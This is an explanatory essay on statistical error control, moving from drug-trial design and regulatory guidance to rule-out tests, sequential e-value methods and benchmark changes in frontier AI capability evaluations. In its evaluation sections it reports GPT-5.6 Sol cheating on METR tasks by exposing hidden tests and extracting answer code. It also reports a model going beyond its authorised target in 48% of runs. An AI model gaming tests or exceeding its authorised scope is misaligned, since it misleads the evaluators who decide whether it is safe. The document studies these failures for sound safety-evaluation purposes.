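The choice of prior matters for policy. Suppose a regulator reviews drugs of which nine in ten do nothing and the tenth works as planned, and sponsors claim success whenever Z exceeds 1.96. With one look per trial, about 20% of the claimed successes are useless drugs. With five uncorrected looks, about 40% are. A Bayesian can fairly answer that the prior should reflect the 90% failure rate, and that a board using such a prior would demand much stronger evidence. But the sponsor usually proposes the prior and profits from a favourable one, whereas the regulator can limit Type I error without having to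 agree with the sponsor on how many drugs work.

The likelihood principle is persuasive as an account of what one set of data shows, given a model that everyone accepts. It is much less useful for deciding what rule a regulator should set for sponsors who can choose their own designs. That decision seems to require knowing the error rate of the whole procedure, even if the board reads the results as posterior probabilities.

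### The BNT162b2 vaccine trial

Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of their Covid-19 vaccine, BNT162b2, combined the two approaches. Its analysis was Bayesian, but the sponsors chose the thresholds to keep the overall Type I error rate at or below 2.5%. The trial randomised more than 43,000 people equally to vaccine or placebo. The null hypothesis was that the vaccine prevented no more than 30% of cases.

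With equal follow-up in both groups, the vaccinated group's expected share of all cases is θ = (1 − VE)/(2 − VE), where VE is the vaccine's efficacy. At 30% efficacy, θ is 0.41. The protocol gave θ a beta prior with parameters 0.700102 and 1, which has a mean of 0.41 and carries about as much information as 1.7 cases. The vaccine would succeed if the posterior probability that its efficacy exceeded 30% was above 99.5% at an interim analysis or 98.6% at the final analysis.

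| Total cases | Posterior probability required | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Observed efficacy at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.5% | 6 | 77% |
| 62 | 99.5% | 15 | 68% |
| 92 | 99.5% | 25 | 63% |
| 120 | 99.5% | 35 | 59% |
| 164 | 98.6% | 53 | 52% |

The thresholds have the shape of a Haybittle–Peto boundary. If the sponsors had used a 97.5% threshold at every analysis, a vaccine with 30% efficacy would have passed roughly 7% of the time. Because the prior was so weak, the Bayesian method changed how the sponsors expressed the results far more than it changed the results themselves.

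The sponsors dropped the 32-case analysis after discussions with FDA and ran their first analysis at 94 cases. The final count was 170 cases, with 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%. A result that strong would have succeeded under any of the methods in dispute.

### FDA's draft guidance

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft published in January, covers trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. The usual success criterion is Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. Berry Consultants' *Guide to the draft FDA Bayesian guidance 2026* calls such criteria by far the most common decision rules.

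The draft accepts more than one way to choose c. A sponsor can calibrate it to keep the family-wise error rate at 2.5%, as in the vaccine trial. FDA considers this suitable when Bayesian methods are used to run a complex adaptive design, or when the prior carries little information. The calibration has to cover all interim looks. The draft also allows sceptical priors as an alternative to stricter thresholds, and enthusiastic priors for futility stopping, but notes that sceptical priors have not been standard practice.

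If the prior accurately summarises existing evidence, the sponsor can instead interpret the posterior probability directly and argue that the remaining chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. A further option is to set the threshold by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one.

When FDA agrees that a trial needs no calibration, the sponsor reports different measures of performance, such as the share of simulated successes in which the drug really worked. The sponsor draws the simulated effects from a "design prior", which can differ from the prior used in the analysis. The sponsor should also include pessimistic versions of the design prior, to show how often the trial would be wrong if its own prior was too optimistic. FDA warns that the results depend more on the prior in small trials and at early looks.

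Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the draft as permitting Bayesian methods but demanding justification. Some Bayesians were less pleased. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, noted that calibration to Type I error came first among the proposed approaches, which "does not sound encouraging". The order seems less important than the option to forgo calibration, which a sponsor can use only with FDA's agreement.

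### ICH and borrowed data

ICH is more cautious. A footnote to the Bayesian section of its E20 draft says that the text is "not fully harmonized" and that broad use of these methods may not be justified in all situations. In slides from September 2025, Petavy and Rantell (2025) list the general requirements for Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials among the points on which consensus was hard to reach. EMA's page on the draft, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, asks for more examples of where the methods could be useful.

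The draft raises few objections when Bayesian calculations only guide the adaptations and the final test controls Type I error. Its example is a nonbinding futility rule based on predictive probability, which averages conditional power over the posterior distribution and so avoids a choice between the planned effect and the current trend. In the earlier futility example, conditional power is 51% under the planned effect and 4% under the current trend, while predictive probability is about 10% with a flat prior and 7% with the sceptical one.

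ICH asks for much more when the prior borrows data from outside the trial. The sponsor should explain why a trial without borrowing isn't feasible, list all relevant sources and justify leaving any out. It should also set a maximum amount of borrowing, simulate what happens if the outside data and the trial data conflict, and report the trial data on their own. The design must still control the chance of a false positive.

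Berry Consultants, which has a commercial interest in adaptive designs, objected that the section largely equates Bayesian methods with borrowing. The firm wrote that in the vast majority of adaptive trials that use Bayesian methods, the prior carries little information and new data soon outweigh it. It also argued that holding a trial to the usual Type I error rate defeats the purpose of borrowing.

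Suppose a sponsor combines a new trial with an earlier study a quarter of its size, which gave a Z of 2.0, and counts the earlier data at full weight. The posterior probability of benefit passes 97.5% if the new trial's own Z exceeds 1.19, which happens 12% of the time when the drug has no effect in the new patients. To reduce that rate to 2.5%, the sponsor would have to raise the posterior threshold to 99.6%. The new trial would then need a Z of 1.96 by itself, the same as it would need without the earlier study.

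The arithmetic supports Berry Consultants, and the firm accepts that sponsors should calculate the 12% and that the acceptable rate should depend on the setting. But sponsors tend to run a large trial because an earlier one looked good, so the borrowed estimate is likely to be too high, for the same reason that estimates from trials that stop early are. The firm's preferred remedy is dynamic borrowing, which gives the old data less weight when the new data disagree. This reduces the risk, though a small new trial may not reveal the disagreement. FDA has accepted borrowing in at least one approval, that of Rebyota in 2022. The phase 3 trial of Rebyota, which prevents recurrent *C. difficile* infection, formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product.

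## Defining errors, looks and endpoints in a frontier AI evaluation

In most of the trials described so far, the sponsor wanted to show that a treatment had an effect. A developer that tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities usually hopes to show that an effect is absent or small, as in the LIGHT trial, which was designed to rule out a doubling of cardiovascular events. If the developer copies the statistics of an ordinary efficacy trial, it will limit the rate of false alarms but not the more dangerous error of missing a capability that the model has.

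### Suites, thresholds and safety cases

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has one of the best-known evaluation suites. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises each model's results as a 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%.

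Developers compare such results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has High and Critical thresholds for several kinds of risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The conclusion about Sol is a rule-out claim, meaning a claim that a dangerous capability is below a stated threshold.

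Rule-out claims often support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model lacks a dangerous capability, the argument doesn't have to depend on safeguards that someone might get around.

A rule-out claim requires the upper end of the confidence interval to lie below the threshold. METR's best estimate of the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That interval would rule out a hypothetical threshold of eight hours but not one of five, even though the best estimate was well below five hours.

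### Which hypothesis to start from

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a 10% success rate on a type of simulated cyberattack, and the model fails all ten attempts. If the null hypothesis is that the model can't carry out the attack, ten failures give no reason to reject it, and the developer may report that it found no evidence of danger. But a model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row. With five attempts, the chance is 59%, so under this null hypothesis a developer is more likely to find no evidence of danger if it tests less.

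For a rule-out claim, the null hypothesis should be that the model is at or above the threshold:

H₀: p ≥ 0.10

The developer clears the model only if its results would be improbable for a model at the threshold. A Type I error is then a false rule-out claim, in which the developer clears a model that is at or above the threshold. Alpha limits the chance of this error, and power is the chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold. If the threshold is a 10% success rate and alpha is 5%, the developer needs 29 attempts without a success, because a model at the threshold would fail all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Models above the threshold are even less likely to be cleared.

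This makes it harder to clear harmless models. A model with a 1% success rate has only a 75% chance of failing all 29 attempts. If the developer instead makes 46 attempts and allows one success, the chance of clearing that model rises to 92%, and the false clearance rate stays below 5%. The extra runs seem justified, since the developer decides how much testing to pay for and other people bear much of the risk of a false clearance.

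Results of zero are common in AI safety reports, and they are stronger evidence when they come from more runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. With 30 independent runs, zero events would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, at one-sided 95% confidence. With 300 runs, the limit would be 1%.

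The null hypothesis also needs a numerical threshold. A threshold of "meaningful" assistance to an attacker can guide expert judgement, but evaluators can't calculate a false clearance rate until someone quantifies how much assistance is meaningful.

### Uplift studies and strict corrections

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to put a number on that assistance. They define harmful capability uplift as the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it:

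U = performance with the model / performance without the model

People in the comparison group can still use search engines and other ordinary tools. A third condition tests the model by itself to show whether the people add anything to what it can do.

They argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so a study should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as a fivefold one, at an alpha of 0.05. They also recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, because strict ones such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks".

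This seems to conflict with the advice for clinical trials, where a strict correction protects the public, because the two fields start from different null hypotheses.

| | Null hypothesis: no uplift | Null hypothesis: at least fivefold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Type I error | False alarm | False clearance |
| Type II error | Missed danger | Failure to clear a safe model |
| Effect of a stricter correction | More missed dangers | Fewer false clearances |
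| Effect of a smaller study | More missed dangers | More safe models left uncleared |

The warning, which resembles Rothman's objection to routine adjustment, is therefore right for a study designed to detect danger. But a developer shouldn't use it to justify lenient corrections when any one of several tests could clear the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues also say a non-significant result doesn't establish safety. They recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one for each limit. A rule-out claim needs only the test against the upper limit, because a model that makes attackers less capable is not a concern.

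In a hypothetical study, 2 of 20 people complete a task with ordinary tools and 5 of 20 complete it with the model. The estimated uplift is 2.5-fold, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 11. The test of no uplift gives a p-value of 0.24, which could be wrongly presented as reassuring. The test of a fivefold uplift gives a one-sided p-value of 0.19, so the study can't rule out a fivefold uplift either. If the model gave no help and 10% of people succeeded in both groups, a study would need roughly 60 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a fivefold uplift.

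The ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without the model. The framework treats this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability, and calls for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite ratio can easily be a false alarm. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups of 20, there is a 23% chance that nobody will succeed without the model and at least one person will succeed with it. A developer can respond by running a larger study, which is a far smaller burden than the harm a false clearance might cause.

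### Trial terms in an AI evaluation

The main terms carry over once the null hypothesis is clear, though some of the matches are less obvious than they look.

| Clinical trial | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Treatment | The model and its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps |
| Participant | A task in a capability test, or a person in an uplift study |
| Endpoint | The score for one dangerous capability |
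| Look | Any point at which the results could lead the developer to clear the model |
| Information | 1 divided by the variance of the score |
| Stopping for efficacy | Clearing the model before the planned end of testing |
| Stopping for futility | Ending the tests because the model can no longer pass |

Running a task again is more like measuring the same patient again than enrolling a new one. It shows how reliably the model can do that task, but little about other tasks.

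Looks are also easy to miss, because few evaluations have a monitoring committee or a timetable for interim analyses. METR first tries out a new model on a small development set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Choices made on the development set don't raise the error rate on the test set, just as choosing a dose in one trial doesn't affect the false positive rate of the next trial.

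METR says that its infrastructure sometimes breaks, that tasks may need fixing, and that human reviewers check runs flagged for cheating before scores are final. Restarting after a server failure is harmless if the decision to restart doesn't depend on the scores. But each rerun counts as another look if the developer can repair the suite, rerun it and clear the model whenever the new score is low enough.

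Adding attempts after a disappointing result has the same effect. Suppose the developer plans 29 attempts with no successes allowed. The model succeeds once, so the developer extends the test to 46 attempts and allows one success. Each rule alone has a false clearance rate below 5%, but a model at the 10% threshold has a 7.2% chance of passing one or the other. If the developer can extend the test again to 61 attempts and allow two successes, the rate reaches 9.0%.

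### One clean test set or all of them

Suppose the developer has five test sets, each with ten attempts at different tasks, and the model's success rate is 10% on all of them. Each set has a 35% chance of showing no successes. If the developer may report any one set as its evidence, the chance of at least one clean set is

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ = 0.88

If all five must be clean, the false clearance rate is 0.35⁵, or 0.5%. The same model with the same runs can therefore have an 88% or a 0.5% chance of false clearance, depending on a rule that may not appear in the final report.

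The 0.5% figure applies only if the model is at the threshold on every set. If the sets measure different capabilities, the model might have a 10% success rate at cyberattacks and no ability at the other four. Those four sets will never produce a success, so the false clearance rate will be 35%. To limit it to 5% in every case, the developer needs a 5% test for each capability. If no successes are allowed, each test needs 29 attempts, for a total of 145.

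No further correction is necessary if the developer will clear the model only when it passes all five tests. Trials can test co-primary endpoints at full alpha for the same reason. Requiring every test to pass again reduces power. A model with a 1% success rate on each of the five tasks has only a 23% chance of passing every test. Using 46 attempts per task, with one success allowed, raises this to 67% but takes 230 attempts in total.

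Companies may also make a separate claim for each capability, as OpenAI does when it assigns different levels for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement. If a model is at the threshold for five unrelated capabilities and the developer tests each at 5%, the chance of at least one false clearance is 22.6%, as with five unrelated endpoints in a trial. Testing each at 5% seems defensible if each clearance only removes the safeguards for that capability, but the developer needs to divide the alpha among the tests if any clearance would be enough to release the model.

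### Stopping when the model succeeds

Stopping early to clear a model uses alpha. If the developer plans 29 attempts but clears the model after 15 with no successes, the false clearance rate is 21%. Stopping early to declare the model dangerous uses no alpha. Under the rule of no successes in 29 attempts, the model can't pass after one success, so ending the test then doesn't create a new way to pass. A nonbinding futility rule is safe for the same reason.

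The developer can therefore check for danger after every attempt. A model with a 50% success rate will fail the test after two attempts on average, and a model at the 10% threshold after about nine or ten. Stopping early matters when each run takes days or when continuing would expose staff or outside systems to risk.

The developer may also continue after a success, perhaps to learn how the model did it, as long as the success still counts. If the developer instead discards the first series and runs another 29 attempts, the false clearance rate rises from 4.7% to 9.2%.

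If the test ends early, the developer can say only that it hasn't cleared the model, and it can apply safeguards on that basis. It can't conclude that the model is dangerous, because a model with a true success rate of 1% has almost a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. To establish that the success rate is above 10%, the developer needs a separate test whose alpha limits the chance of a false alarm.

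### Related tasks count for less

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the 10% success rate means the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. Ten attempts at one task would then be clean 90% of the time, not 35%.

Tasks also come in families that need similar skills. If a suite has n tasks in families of m, and the results of two tasks in the same family have a correlation of ρ, the suite has about as much information as

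n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent tasks. With 100 tasks in 20 families of five and a correlation of 0.3, the result is about 45. An analyst who treats all 100 as independent will make the standard error too small by a third. A rule-out test at a nominal 5% would then have a false clearance rate of about 13%.

Repeated runs of the same task can be strongly correlated. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.67. Six runs of one task then give only about as much information as 1.4 runs of separate tasks, and even unlimited runs would give no more than 1.5. The developer would learn more about the model's overall success rate by adding tasks than by adding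 runs.

In March 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, according to METR (2026). The analysis gives less weight to each task in a large family. To calculate the confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks. This accounts for correlation between tasks in the same family and between attempts at the same task, and is one reason the intervals are wide, often a factor of two in each direction.

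### When evaluators change a suite

Clinical trials can change their size, population or endpoint partway through, but they usually keep the same measuring instrument, such as a blood pressure cuff. AI evaluators often have to repair theirs. Recent cases involve changes to the tasks, the analysis, the scoring and the model. Few of these cases were formal rule-out tests, but in each one, if a clearance had depended on the result, the developer would have had to decide how to handle the change.

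#### METR's tasks and curve fitting

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time estimate of 53 others. The tasks it changed or removed generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. METR also moved its runs to different software, which had a relatively small effect.

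GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes (confidence interval 68 to 281) on METR's old task suite to 214 minutes (117 to 480) on the new one, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them. If clearance required the upper bound to be below a hypothetical threshold of five hours, a developer could have cleared GPT-5 on the old suite but not on the new one. The developer would have had to decide which suite the threshold referred to, and whether a clearance already issued should stand.

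That March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting by removing a penalty on steep slopes that had made every curve too shallow. The shallow curves had raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and the correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. METR then tested other reasonable ways to analyse the data. The table gives some results for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time.

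| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human completion times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because a better record on easy tasks shortens the model's time horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the standard curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. A developer that uses the 50% horizon as a danger threshold should know that better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's score.

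Other choices raise the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, but a rule-out claim depends on the horizon itself.

If the threshold were ten hours, someone who compared only the best estimates with it could clear Opus 4.6 by choosing any row of the table except the first. With intervals that extend to twice the estimate, no row would support clearing it. Comparing the upper end of the interval with the threshold therefore gives some protection against someone picking a convenient analysis, though it can't replace choosing the analysis in advance.

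METR has since changed its suite again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite now includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such a task adds a new endpoint that depends on human judgement, so a threshold set on automatically scored tasks doesn't apply to it.

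#### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 raised a problem with scoring because they detected more cheating than with any other public model METR had tested on the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In some tasks, the model submitted code that revealed information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
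|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

These are different estimands. Counting the attempts as failures measures what the model does within the rules. Counting them as successes measures its ability to get a passing score by any means. Discarding them removes all the data from several long tasks, which have the most influence on the estimate.

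None of the three ways to handle cheating measures exactly what a safety case needs. A model that cheats on a task might also be able to complete it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can lead to a false clearance. Counting it as a success is cautious, but a model that can find an answer key may be unable to do the work. The developer could instead close the loophole and rerun the task, but would then have to decide whether to repeat every run or only those where it caught the model cheating.

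METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That judgement may well be correct, but it is an expert opinion whose false clearance rate is unknown.

#### Faulty problems in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

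FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch would publish new scores after a human check. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported in June that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

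Errors like these can make a rule-out test worthless. If a third of the answer keys are wrong and reject correct answers, a model that can solve every problem will score about 67%. A developer that rules out the capability at scores below 70% would wrongly clear this model every time. More runs wouldn't reveal the fault, because they would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong score.

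Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the corrected version of FrontierMath showed a significant increase in AI mathematical ability. If a model scores higher on the corrected version than on the old one, the old version understated its ability. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects posts from Epoch, says that scores rose, rankings stayed broadly similar, and Epoch calculated new scores for some notable models. Stable rankings help readers who want to know which model is best, but they are less useful to a developer with a fixed threshold, since every model could cross it without the rankings changing.

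OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software bugs, covered 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found signs that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. A developer relying on it would have had to repair the affected problems, remove them or replace the whole benchmark.

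How OpenAI selected the problems also matters. An audit of failures can find correct answers that the tests rejected, but not wrong answers that they accepted, so its corrections tend to raise scores. A review for cheating mainly covers apparent successes, so it tends to lower scores. For a rule-out claim, raising scores is cautious. A developer that searches only the successes for errors makes false clearance more likely, even if every correction is justified.

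#### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The model can also change during testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10.

These results don't establish that the model's ability had doubled. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the checkpoints runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points, and Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. If both checkpoints had the same 45% success rate, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

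Ten attempts are enough for some decisions. If the threshold is the ability to complete the attack at all, one genuine completion crosses it and the developer needs no further runs. If the threshold is a 50% completion rate, neither result would support clearing the model at the 5% level, because a model at that threshold has a 17% chance of completing three or fewer of the ten attempts. The institute would need about 56 attempts with each checkpoint to have a 90% chance of detecting a real rise in the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

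## Testing when a suite or a series of models has no fixed end

An alpha spending function releases alpha according to the share of the planned information that a trial has collected. AI evaluators often have no planned total. They add tasks when the old ones become too easy, extend a test when the result is unclear, and run the suite again whenever a new model appears.

A developer could guess the total number of tasks, but a wrong guess can leave too little alpha for the looks it takes. Suppose it wants to rule out a success rate of 20% or more, plans for 1,000 tasks, and uses an O'Brien–Fleming-type function with a one-sided alpha of 0.025. After 100 tasks, so little alpha is available that even 100 straight failures would not rule out that rate, although 17 straight failures would be enough in a fixed test of 17 tasks. If the developer plans for 100 tasks instead, it has no alpha left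 for any test after that. It could spend half of the remaining alpha at every look and never run out, but the tenth look would get only 0.00002.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 when that hypothesis is true. One way to build an e-value is to bet against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the model succeeds on at least 20% of tasks. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 each time the model fails a task, and multiplies it by 0.2 each time the model succeeds. If the success rate is exactly 20%, the expected multiplier is

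0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1

If the success rate p is above the threshold, the stake is multiplied on average by 1.2 − p, which is less than 1. The stake can therefore grow on average only if the model's success rate is below the threshold.

Statisticians call the running stake Wₙ a test martingale, or a test supermartingale if its expected multiplier can be below 1. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the null hypothesis is true,

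P(Wₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1, makes only fair bets, and stops as soon as the stake reaches 40. No stopping rule makes fair bets profitable on average, so the expected final stake is at most 1. The chance of reaching 40 is then at most 1 in 40, because a higher chance would push the expected stake above 1. An evaluator who clears the model when the stake reaches 40 therefore has a false clearance rate of at most 2.5%, however often they look and whenever they stop.

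If a model fails every task, the running product passes 40 after 21 tasks, because 1.2²¹ is about 46. The fixed-size test needs 17 tasks, because a model at the threshold would fail all 17 only 2.3% of the time. The sequential test needs four more because it allows testing to continue without a plan.

| Successes | Tasks needed in a fixed-size test | Tasks needed in the betting test |
|---|---|---|
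| 0 | 17 | 21 |
| 1 | 26 | 31 |
| 2 | 34 | 40 |

The developer has to choose one row of the fixed-size column before testing. If it starts with 17 tasks and moves down a row whenever the model has one success too many, the false clearance rate reaches 4.5% by the third row. With the betting test, the developer can keep testing past the last row, and a model at the threshold still has only about a 2.2% chance of ever reaching 40.

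The evaluator could also bet everything, multiplying the stake by 1.25 after each failure and by zero after a success. This version needs only 17 straight failures, the same as the fixed-size test, but it can't recover from a single success. Betting only part of the stake takes four more tasks but makes recovery possible.

The best multipliers depend on the model's true success rate. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.2 suit a model with a 4% success rate, for which the stake reaches 40 after about 34 tasks on average. With the same multipliers, a model with a 10% success rate would need more than a thousand tasks, but multipliers of 1.125 and 0.5 would reduce that to about 100. An evaluator who doesn't know which rate to expect can put half the stake on each bet and add up the results, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed to reach 40 to 23. The evaluator may also change the bet during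 the test, but has to set it before seeing the result it applies to.

Running such a test for every possible success rate gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value, however often the evaluator checks the results. For a candidate rate m, the evaluator multiplies the stake by 1 + m for a failure and by m for a success, and discards the candidate once its stake reaches 40. After 50 straight failures, the upper limit is 7.7%. An ordinary one-sided 97.5% limit is 7.1%, but it is valid only if the evaluator planned to stop at 50.

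### Multiplying evidence from successive versions

Suppose the model fails 15 tasks and succeeds on one, which leaves the stake at 3.1. The developer finds this inconclusive and writes 15 new tasks, all of which the model fails. These failures multiply the stake by 15.4, to 47.5, so the developer can clear the model. The 15 new failures alone would not have been enough in a fixed-size test.

The developer extended the suite because of the earlier result, but this does no harm. If E₁ is the e-value from the first version and E₂ the one from the second, then under the null hypothesis

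E[E₁ × E₂] = E[E₁ × E(E₂ | first results)] ≤ E[E₁] ≤ 1

The inner expectation is conditional on the first results and any decision based on them. As long as it is at most 1, the reason for the extension doesn't matter. Combination tests rest on a similar argument but need a formula for a stated number of stages, whereas a developer can keep multiplying e-values for any number of versions.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, state the general condition that each factor must be non-negative and have an expected value of at most 1, given everything seen so far, under every possibility the null hypothesis allows. Rerunning old tasks can break this condition. If a model always fails a particular task, a second run is certain to multiply the stake by 1.2 but provides no new evidence.

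When two versions share tasks, the developer can average their e-values instead. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) notes that averages remain valid even when the e-values depend on each other, while products generally require independence. E-values of 30 and 50 from overlapping versions would average 40, just enough to clear the model. But the developer must have planned to run both versions regardless of the first result. Otherwise it could run the second only when the shared tasks had already gone well.

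The order of the tasks matters too. A model that succeeds on 20% of a suite may fail all of its hardest tasks, so an evaluator who starts with those could reach 40 before getting to the easier ones. Drawing the tasks at random prevents this. If the claim concerns only the tasks in a finite suite, the multipliers also have to change as fewer tasks remain, because the results so far affect which results are possible on the rest.

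Both versions must also test the same claim. If the second version is harder, a 20% success rate on it requires more ability, so clearing the model at 20% on both would be too lenient. The developer might decide that 10% on the harder version corresponds to the original threshold. It would have to decide this before running the new tasks, and would then use multipliers of 1.1 and 0.1 for them.

### Sequential tests of language models

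Several papers from 2026 apply sequential testing to language models, mostly to save money or compare models. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to clinical practice. It applies Pocock's method to the records of 206 vision-language models on a benchmark of 14,400 examples. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the examples, and estimating it to within 1.5 points took about half. Much of that reduction comes from accepting a wider interval, and a smaller fixed test could achieve that part too.

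The savings are more informative for deciding which of two models is better. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, those that differed by more than two points usually needed at most 40% of the benchmark. The method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, though it could use the whole benchmark if needed. Arviv and colleagues had to set the number of looks in advance and did not correct for comparing many pairs. Their method therefore suits a benchmark of known size better than a suite that keeps growing.

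Khosravi and Huo's method for leaderboards sets no limit on the number of looks. It runs a separate bet for each ordered pair of models, with the stake split among gamblers who each bet a different fraction of their share. For every possible ranking, it averages the stakes that should stay small if that ranking is true, and it discards the ranking when the average reaches 1/α. This is closed testing with one test per ranking. In simulations with six equally good models and 200 looks, standard 95% intervals for the ranks were wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, while the new method was wrong in 1.6%.

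They also replayed the results of 395 models on six benchmarks. Finding the top three on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were far below the top three. When only the 20 best models were compared, it took 31%. Halfway through the ARC-Challenge science questions, the method still could not confirm any of the differences among the top 20. The list of models also has to be fixed at the start, so the guarantee does not cover models added later.

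Hsu and Shekhar estimate one model's accuracy, using earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative. On synthetic sets of 500 questions, no selection method was best in every case, and random selection was often competitive. If a method gives some questions a very small chance of selection, their answers must be weighted heavily, so its bets have to be cautious. A developer with a small suite probably gains little from anything more complex than random order.

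The same problem affects tests that use an AI judge to reduce human labelling. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a test for whether an update made a model better, worse or neither, within a set tolerance. The judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, and humans check a sample. The usual approach rarely checks prompts where the judge is confident, so a single confident mistake would have a very large effect on the estimate, and the test has to keep its bets small to allow for one. With this approach, the test needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The new method checks each prompt at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction, and it needed fewer labels in total than the alternatives.

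For the three-way decision, Zhou and colleagues run four one-sided tests, each rejecting its null hypothesis when its stake reaches 2/α. Whatever the true change is, a wrong decision requires rejecting one of two true null hypotheses, so the total error rate is at most α.

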